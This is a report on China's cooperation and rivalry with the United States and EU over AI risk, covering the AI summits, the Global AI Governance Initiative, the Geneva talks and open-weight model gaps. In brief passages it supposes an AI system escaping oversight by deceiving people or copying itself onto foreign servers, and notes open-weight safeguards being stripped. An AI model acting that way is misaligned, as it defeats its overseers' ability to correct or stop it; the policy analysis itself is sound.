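# China's cooperation with the United States and the European Union on AI risk, and its rivalry with them

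## China's offers to cooperate and the competition behind them

China and the United States develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence, and both governments say they will cooperate against its dangers while competing to lead in it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The day after the meeting, analysts warned that new American restrictions on AI chips could strain the two countries' détente (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

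Since 2023 the Chinese government has offered to cooperate with the United States and the European Union, and has made similar offers at the United Nations. American officials also offer to cooperate, but in a cooler tone. In September 2026 Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, whether or not it surpasses humans. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to the Reuters story *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The European Union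 builds few frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Its influence comes from its AI Act, a law that Chinese and American companies must follow to sell in Europe.

### Which AI risks cross borders

Diplomats use "AI risk" to mean four kinds of harm from AI. In misuse, someone uses a working system to cause harm, such as by breaking into a bank's network or designing a pathogen. In an accident, the system fails to do what its operators wanted. Military escalation is the danger that AI in weapons, or in software that advises commanders, pushes a crisis toward war, for instance by mistaking an exercise for an attack or leaving officers too little time to think. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

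Many of the harms AI causes stay inside one country. If a hospital's software misreads scans, or a bank's program turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another, the government there can deal with it alone. But cyberattacks can reach any connected computer, and a pathogen that escapes in one country can infect people everywhere. An AI system that was no longer under its operators' control might copy itself onto foreign servers, where the government that first noticed would have no authority. Most accidents are local, but a failure in financial trading or telecommunications can spread to other countries.

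Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing gave the Associated Press a similar list before the September summit, saying that talks could deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological misuse, major model failures and loss of human control (published by ABC News as *China and the US are competing for AI dominance*, 2026). Sun added that Chinese governance documents name finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport as areas that frontier AI may put at risk. The American government worries about attacks on the same kinds of infrastructure.

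Misuse crosses borders most easily through open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users who have the weights can remove those guardrails, as Semafor noted in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Some models have few guardrails to begin with. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *Open-weight models*, a running collection by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of its successor, GLM-5.3. The model used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks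 on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Once such a model is released, neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government can recall it.

The Chinese and American governments would both lose if a criminal gang used AI to shut down a power grid. But each also fears what the other's army and intelligence services could do with the technology, and making one side safer from those uses may require the other to give up an advantage. This is why American officials often speak of "shared" risks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, used the word in September to describe what the United States wanted to discuss.

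Loss of control over AI should be the clearest risk that China and the United States share, since neither would benefit from a system that nobody can stop. But the analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe is, and a government that thinks it unlikely will give up little to prevent it. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thought both sides wanted to avoid disaster but would find aggressive joint action very difficult because they value AI for global competition.

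### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, still the basic text of China's position, on October 18, 2023. He did so at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations sent the text to the Secretary-General with a covering note (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

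The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is about two pages long. On safety, China asks the organisations that develop AI to ensure it "always remains under human control", to make its workings easier to explain and predict, and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It wants governments to test AI and manage it in tiers according to risk. It also asks major countries in particular to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. The initiative also covers privacy, bias and ethics review, which are mostly matters for each country's own law.

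Much of the rest of the text is about access to AI. China says that every country should be equally entitled to build and use AI, however large or powerful it is and however it is governed, and that richer countries should help developing ones do so. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and barriers that disrupt the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the United States had by then been restricting sales of advanced chips to China for a year.

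In 2023 China went only as far as supporting discussions "within the United Nations framework" about setting up an international institution. Chinese officials have since described the UN as the main channel for governing AI.

The Initiative is both a safety proposal and a complaint about American policy. A sceptic in Washington would point out that it calls for both restraint and access to technology, so anyone who endorses the whole document also endorses the case against chip controls. A Chinese official could reply that no country will accept safety rules from a group that excludes it. The text does not make either safety cooperation or access a condition of the other, so only China's conduct when access was refused can show whether it would cooperate on safety without it.

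China's position has changed little in three years. At the White House in September 2026, Xi again said that AI must always stay under human control. That month Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development and for continued limits on China's AI development. China's foreign ministry dismissed the warnings about China as "fearmongering" and said that all parties should work together.

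### Who speaks for China

Several Chinese government bodies share responsibility for AI. The foreign ministry handles diplomacy at the United Nations, arms control and replies to foreign critics. The Ministry of Commerce conducts trade talks and administers China's export controls. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and has issued ethics rules for it. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, drafts the national plans for promoting AI across Chinese industries.

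The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and writes many of the binding rules for AI services. It released the Initiative's text at home, as IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) noted. Within weeks, Gao Lin, one of its bureau directors, proposed at a meeting of the national cybersecurity standards committee that the Initiative guide the drafting of standards and be part of exchanges with other countries. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, recorded the proposal. So at least one agency with power over Chinese companies meant to use the Initiative both at home and abroad.

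In 2026 China's trade officials took the lead in talks with the United States. Vice Premier He Lifeng headed the Chinese team that met Bessent in New York on September 20. The report by the official news agency Xinhua, *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), is almost entirely about trade, with one sentence on AI at the end. Four days later a commerce ministry spokesperson said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

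He Lifeng outranks any minister, and the trade talks had reached their eighth round, so the choice gave AI a channel that both leaders already used. It also tied AI to the bargaining over tariffs, and a breakdown there could end the AI talks too. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that the AI conversation was already "getting caught in the ups and downs" of the wider relationship. Trade negotiators can agree that each country will warn the other about a dangerous AI incident, but other officials will have to recognise such an incident and decide what they may disclose. If the cyberspace regulator or the security services have no part in the arrangement, the promise may not reach the people who would have to keep it. The United States has a similar problem, since its lead negotiator runs the Treasury.

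### How close the competition is

The usual measure of the race is how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. This generally means comparing open-weight models with closed ones, because leading Chinese developers mostly publish their models' weights, while the top American companies keep theirs private and sell access.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. As of December 3, 2026, the leading closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. By this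 measure, China leads the United States by about three months in models that anyone can download.

The lag depends heavily on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day each day. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that "resets every release cycle", which fits Raschka's numbers. In September, Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of its price.

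The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI put the average general lag since January 2026 at four months, but the lag in hacking ability is longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The two groups used different tests, so the October figure does not mean that the gap had widened again.

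Public benchmarks probably overstate the performance of open models somewhat, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Together, these estimates suggest that in late 2026 China's best open models trail the public American frontier by about three to seven months, depending on the task. None of the estimates includes unreleased models from either country, so the distance to the best unreleased American models is unknown.

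With a gap that small, AI in both countries is capable enough to cause the harms described above, which gives their governments a reason to talk. The small gap also makes restraint look risky, because the other country could take the lead. Amodei, while announcing a precautionary slowdown, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman, head of the rival company OpenAI, wrote that no amount of "American competitive pressure" could justify recklessness. Trump has favored moving fast, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins".

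Each government also accuses the other of competing unfairly. Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Kratsios wrote a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, as Axios reported in *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The Chinese government accuses the United States of seeking an AI monopoly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting was warm but did not resolve the disputes over chips and export controls. Before the September summit, Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant at Ankura, told the Associated Press that the two countries had "quite narrow" room to collaborate on AI.

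### Four tests of cooperation under rivalry

Governments can easily announce cooperation, and a friendly summit is weak evidence of how they will behave when relations worsen. Four tests help distinguish firmer commitments from weaker ones. They apply equally to China, the United States and the European Union.

One test of cooperation is whether contact continues after a quarrel, for example over sanctions, a spying case, arms sales to Taiwan or new chip rules. It matters whether the next meeting takes place, how soon, and whether officials of similar rank attend. A government may also cut one channel and keep another, so it helps to know which body ran each. Continued contact is limited evidence of cooperation, since officials can meet for years without deciding anything.

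**Is the promise specific?** A specific promise says who will do what, and when or in what event, clearly enough that an outsider could tell if someone broke it. The Initiative's line about human control is not specific, because it doesn't say what control consists of or who must show that they have it. A duty to warn the other government within a day of any AI-driven attack on a power grid would be specific. Vague language can still be useful, because rivals can often agree on nothing else at first, and some vague texts later become precise.

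If a state promises only what it would have done anyway, keeping the promise is little evidence that it is willing to cooperate. Stronger evidence would be a sacrifice, such as delaying a model, giving up a weapon or admitting an embarrassing failure to a rival. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a pledge has changed what China does, because China regulates AI for its own reasons, including political control, and may have adopted a rule that matches an international pledge for those reasons alone. Promises that require little can still be useful. Confidence-building measures are modest steps, such as notifications, that lower the chance of misunderstanding between rivals, and they work partly because they require so little. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, argued before the September summit that talks on how to report an AI emergency could build "technical confidence over time".

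Verification means checking that another party keeps its promise without trusting its word. Some acts are easy to check because they are public, such as a vote at the United Nations, a new law or the release of a model's weights. Much of what matters in AI is harder to check because it happens inside data centres and military networks, and software is far easier to copy and hide than a missile. In November, Trump and Xi agreed on a human role in military decisions, but this is hard to verify because a weapon that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that does not.

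## The Bletchley declaration and the AI summits that followed

China, the United States and the European Union first signed a joint text on the dangers of frontier AI on November 1, 2023, at Bletchley Park in England. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The EU signed the main text at all four summits, while China, the United States and Britain each signed at three. Bletchley and New Delhi were the only summits where all four parties signed, and the New Delhi text omitted the dangers that had prompted the first summit.

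### How China came to be invited

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the AI Safety Summit in June 2023. In September his foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China, arguing that the government could not protect the public from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. The timing was awkward because newspapers had just revealed that police had arrested a researcher in the British Parliament on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025.

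Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him shortly before the summit to ask him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that the Chinese government sees AI as a tool for state control and national security, and that Britain should work with its allies instead. Sunak had already defended the invitation in a speech on October 26, saying that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage "all of the world's leading AI powers".

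Truss's objection is strong if such a summit is meant to reach agreement on how AI should be used, since the British and Chinese governments differ over surveillance and censorship. It is weaker if the aim is to prevent accidents and misuse that cross borders, because allies cannot make Chinese models safe by agreeing among themselves. Sunak's government tried to serve both purposes by inviting China to the first day and holding a smaller meeting on the second.

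China accepted the invitation to the Bletchley summit, although the United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips two weeks earlier. It sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who shared the stage at the opening with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Wu repeated the Global AI Governance Initiative's call for equal rights to AI, urged countries to share knowledge about the technology, and offered to talk about AI safety with all sides.

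### What the signatories agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They name two sources of danger from frontier models: intentional misuse, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system may not do what people want. They are especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and disinformation, which AI could amplify. They also list more familiar concerns, such as bias, privacy and human rights.

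The governments that signed the Bletchley declaration saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of AI models, but did not say how likely it was. Their wording was more careful than Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) suggested when it reported that they had agreed that AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity. Still, China and the United States had both accepted in writing that loss of control was a real problem, at a time when many politicians thought it was science fiction.

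The commitments are much vaguer than the description of the risks. The signatories "resolve" to work together to identify and understand the risks of frontier AI, and to act on them "as appropriate". That phrase or "where appropriate" occurs five times in the text. Each country is to set its own risk-based policies, and the signatories accept that their approaches may differ. They say that companies developing unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourage them to be open about their plans.

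The declaration does not require signatories to test models, report accidents, delay releases or let anyone check their conduct. It does not cover military AI, which governments have taken up at separate summits. It also does not mention chips or export controls, so China signed without getting its complaint about them into the text. China did get some language about the "digital divide" and helping developing countries build AI capacity, themes that many other countries at the summit shared.

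By the tests set out earlier, this promise was easy to make and mostly unspecific. Outsiders could check two parts of it. The signatories said they would support international research on frontier AI safety and that they expected to meet again in 2024, and they did both.

### The testing group and the Seoul summit

On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments met ten AI companies to discuss testing models. Quartz described the outcome as a deal to vet companies' models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, including the United States, plus the EU. It lists neither China nor any Chinese company, though Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit. The British government had said beforehand that some sessions would be for "like-minded" countries. Seventeen other signatories of the declaration, including India and Brazil, were also absent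 from the group.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted on May 21 and 22, 2024. The leaders met by video on the first day, without China. China took part in the ministers' meeting in Seoul the next day, where 27 countries and the EU signed a second text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The United States and Britain signed it and China did not. (One Chinese company, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined a separate set of safety commitments by companies.)

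The ministers went further than the Bletchley signatories by seeking to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. They gave the examples of a model that could help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons and one that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself.

When the summits first produced a more precise text on frontier risk, China did not sign it. It may have stayed out because a threshold could eventually bind its companies, or because others had drafted the text after the leaders met without China. Chinese officials were still discussing AI elsewhere, and had met American officials in Geneva about it a week earlier.

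The governments that signed in Seoul planned to develop proposals on thresholds in time for the next summit, in France, but the declaration adopted there contained none. The United States had signed in Seoul under President Joe Biden but did not sign the declaration in France.

### Why China joined the expert report but not the network of institutes

The Bletchley summit also led to two lasting bodies, and China belongs to only one of them.

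The first is the panel behind the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. After Bletchley, a British minister described it to Parliament as a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. The panel was modelled on the United Nations' climate panel. An interim edition of the report appeared just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

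About thirty countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, each nominated an expert to advise the writers. China's nominee for the first full report was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two other prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers. The nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers decide what goes in, so governments do not bargain over each line as they do over the climate panel's summaries. China and the United States can take part more easily because neither government has to endorse the findings, but this also means the findings do not commit either of them to anything.

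The second body is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Dawn reported during the Bletchley summit that Britain and the United States had each just announced an institute to assess the risks of new AI systems. Other countries followed, and in Seoul the smaller group of governments agreed to link these institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

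When reporters asked about China's absence before that meeting, Raimondo said that the organisers were still working out who else might come. She added that every country ought to be able to agree on preventing the use of AI in bioterrorism. One practical obstacle was that China had no single national institute to send. Several Chinese research bodies did not present a joint association as their counterpart to the foreign institutes until February 2025. Another was that tests of whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a network can help an attacker, so governments share them most readily with partners they trust.

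China's absence from the network probably had at least as much to do with the members' closer relations with each other as with the sensitivity of the work. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for its general knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in several languages. Chinese testers could have downloaded the same model and run the same tests without learning anything sensitive.

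The split left China helping to describe the risks while others worked out how to measure them. If Chinese and Western testers use different methods, they may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, which would make any later agreement harder to apply.

### Paris and New Delhi turn to investment and access

The "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 had become the "AI Action Summit" by the time France and India co-chaired it in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. Safety was now one subject among several, alongside jobs, energy use and open access. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU.

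About sixty countries, including China and France, endorsed the Paris statement, as did the EU. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a more senior delegate than it had sent to Bletchley. The statement supported AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and called for narrowing digital divides. China could easily support these aims because it had already put most of them in its own Initiative.

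The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. He also warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments, an obvious reference to China. The British government had nearly the opposite objection, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions of national security. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute in June.

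In Paris, the United States declined to sign the joint statement, while China signed it. This counts against the idea that China is always the reluctant party in these meetings, although China had not offered more on safety, since the statement required nothing of it.

All four signed again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration came out a day later than expected, according to Fortune (2026), which called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The first reports counted 88 endorsements, but the list India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) later published has 92: ninety countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

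The declaration has seven themes, which the Indian hosts called "chakras", including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. Most of the practical measures are platforms, charters or guides that the endorsers only "take note of", and nearly all are labelled voluntary. In a short section on "secure and trusted AI", the governments recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry. Neither "safety" nor "risk" appears in the declaration, whereas "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley text.

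*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) called the New Delhi summit a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. This describes the summit accurately, but the word "theoretical" is unfair because the International AI Safety Report was by then collecting evidence on the hazards. The shift did address a legitimate complaint that most countries build no frontier models and have little say in how others make them safe, while the cost of computing power and the shortage of trained people already affect them. China had been making this argument since 2023.

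### Whether wider agreement meant weaker text

| Summit | Main text | Endorsed by | China | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries and the EU | Yes | No | No | Yes |
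| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On its face, the record suggests that governments won wider agreement by weakening the text. China did not endorse the most specific of the four statements. The statement with the most endorsements has the least to do with safety, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

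Weaker wording explains less of the growth in signatories than the totals suggest. Britain invited only a few dozen governments to Bletchley, whereas more than a hundred sent representatives to New Delhi, so the later list of signatories would have been longer whatever the text contained. Weak wording did not guarantee agreement either, since the United States rejected the Paris statement even though it was not binding. American policy had changed with Trump's election, and that alone might have kept the United States from signing another Bletchley Declaration in 2025.

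China and the United States signed the same summit text only when it left both of them free to do as they liked. They agreed at Bletchley on what the dangers were, but the text they signed in New Delhi did not cover that question.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is now trying to put safety back on the agenda. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to broker a global AI agreement. The G20 is a group of major economies that includes China, the United States and the EU. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented Britain as an honest broker.

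The G20 had already adopted an American-led AI agreement, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), at a meeting in North Carolina on September 2. It opens with the promise of AI for industry, productivity and growth. All the members, including China and Russia, backed its preference for existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, though TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) noted that they still differed widely on oversight and safety. Even so, that same week a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

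Burnham set out his own proposal on November 30. In a letter published that day, the AI Security Institute had warned him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for what he calls the Manchester Compact:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
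- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Incident reporting and outside checks would both go beyond anything China and the United States have signed together at the AI summits. So far both are only topics, with no rules, no deadline and no definition of an incident. The institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

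Two of the guardrails could be hard for China to accept. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Chinese companies would probably resist that if the experts came from abroad, and so might American ones. He also wanted developers to concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". Leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and the Chinese government could see a rule against this as another attempt to hold its industry back.

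*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of both the United States and China. American reservations may be as large an obstacle as Chinese ones. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes a plan that faces American doubts, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, with very little time to resolve them.

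China had made no known official reply to the Compact by December 5. Xinhua covered Burnham's announcement as a factual news item, which Beijing Daily ran under a headline about the new cabinet committee on AI that he will chair (*英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会*, 2026). Relations between the two governments were already strained. On November 4 China's foreign ministry had accused Britain of using old claims about hacking to suppress Chinese AI, after Britain's cybersecurity agency discussed China's AI abilities in its annual report. The ministry said this would not help mutual trust (Zhao, 2026, *外交部：英方借“黑客攻击”的“旧瓶”，装打压中国人工智能发展的“新酒*).

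China's stated position on the central principle is close to Burnham's. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun calls for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". Guo also repeats that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, which gives China a ready reason to reject a G20 text it dislikes. Despite that preference, China signed the American compact in September, which required very little of it.

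## The Geneva talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, for their governments' first official talks devoted to AI. They issued no joint statement and did not meet again in that format while Joe Biden was president. Official talks resumed in September 2026, when the two governments also agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

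### The agreement at Woodside

Biden and Xi agreed to the talks on November 15, 2023, at a country estate in Woodside, California, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. AI was a small part of a long meeting that also covered fentanyl, military contacts, Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on the agreement, which says that the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The leaders also disagreed about chips. According to the same readout, Biden said the United States would keep acting to stop others from using advanced American technology against it. Xi pressed him to lift export controls.

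The Chinese government's statement was vaguer. In Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023), Matt Sheehan noted that it listed AI with counter-narcotics and other subjects on which the two governments should cooperate through new or existing channels. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) stated the agreement to hold talks more plainly.

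Sheehan thought American officials should try to learn how China regulates AI, and exchange good practices, before seeking a binding agreement. He reasoned that each country's own rules would do more than any treaty to change how companies build AI. He also warned that Xi's government had not settled which agency would lead its AI diplomacy, since the cyberspace regulator had been the main author of the Global AI Governance Initiative but the science ministry had gone to the Bletchley summit.

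Biden told reporters that experts from the two countries would meet to discuss risk and safety. By the next day, The Washington Times (2023) had reported on American critics who said the Chinese government could not be trusted.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, had seemed convinced in private that AI required some cooperation, but that "their level of urgency was considerably lower than ours" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Five months passed before Wang and the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, agreed in Beijing to hold the meeting, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

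### What each side said it would discuss

An American official told reporters that the talks would focus on risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and would not aim at "any particular deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). American officials did not expect a joint statement, Han reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024). They also ruled out technical collaboration and said that American policies to protect technology were "not up for negotiation", in the words of CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

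The Chinese foreign ministry announced a wider agenda. It said the two sides had agreed to discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last phrase left room for export controls. American participants later complained that the Chinese delegates had changed the subject, but the agenda China announced had allowed for this.

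### Who led the delegations

The officials talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, with about nine people on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department, which administers American export controls, also sent officials.

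Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. According to the ministry's list, translated by Geopolitechs, a blog on Chinese technology policy, he came with officials from the science ministry, the industry and information technology ministry, the economic planning agency, the cyberspace regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

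The Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department normally handles international negotiations on AI. Soon after the talks, Geopolitechs interpreted the choice of Yang's department instead as a sign that China saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States, as it had seen earlier talks on climate change, and only secondarily as a discussion of AI safety. The leaders of the American delegation specialised in technology and security, which suggested that Washington wanted a professional exchange about risks. A 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate similarly interpreted the American choice of leaders as part of a policy aimed at concrete risks that the government could manage directly.

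A diplomat responsible for China's whole relationship with the United States had good reason to raise the chip controls, China's main grievance. Neither leader of the American delegation had permission to negotiate over them.

### How the two readouts differ

The two governments published separate readouts the day after the meeting. The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) with CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the English text on the Chinese government's website.

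| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Topics | Each country's approach to AI safety and managing risk | AI risks, global governance, ways to promote AI's development, and other concerns |
| Aims for AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems that help both richer and poorer countries develop | Technology that puts people first and is beneficial, safe and fair |
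| International rules | More work toward a "global consensus" on safe AI | A global framework and standards, with the UN as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | American "restrictions and repression" |
| Points of agreement | None reported from the meeting | AI brings both opportunities and risks |
| Next steps | The United States sees a need to keep lines of communication open | Both sides will keep carrying out what the presidents agreed in California |

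The American readout omits China's objection to American policy, and the Chinese readout omits the American charge of AI misuse. An Associated Press story, which PBS published as *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse of AI’ by China*, reported both complaints and translated the Chinese one more mildly, as "restrictions and pressure".

The White House gave no examples of misuse. Geopolitechs guessed that it meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, which American officials often raise with China. The White House may also have meant military uses, since an American official had said before the meeting that China's rapid deployment of AI in both civilian and military fields often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

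The Chinese readout repeats the 2023 Initiative's position on global rules. The American readout takes no position on a leading role for the UN and does not use the words "rules" or "standards". Neither text mentions loss of control or nuclear weapons, though The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides had stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from triggering a nuclear war.

### What came of the meeting

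The meeting produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, as China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported a month later. Neither government's readout gave a date for another round. Geopolitechs called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but considered it a success that the two governments had discussed AI calmly while relations were tense.

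In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the Geneva talks had no significant results, but says that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. The readouts do not name those areas, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone did the work. At Woodside, the presidents had promised only that their governments would talk, which they did within six months.

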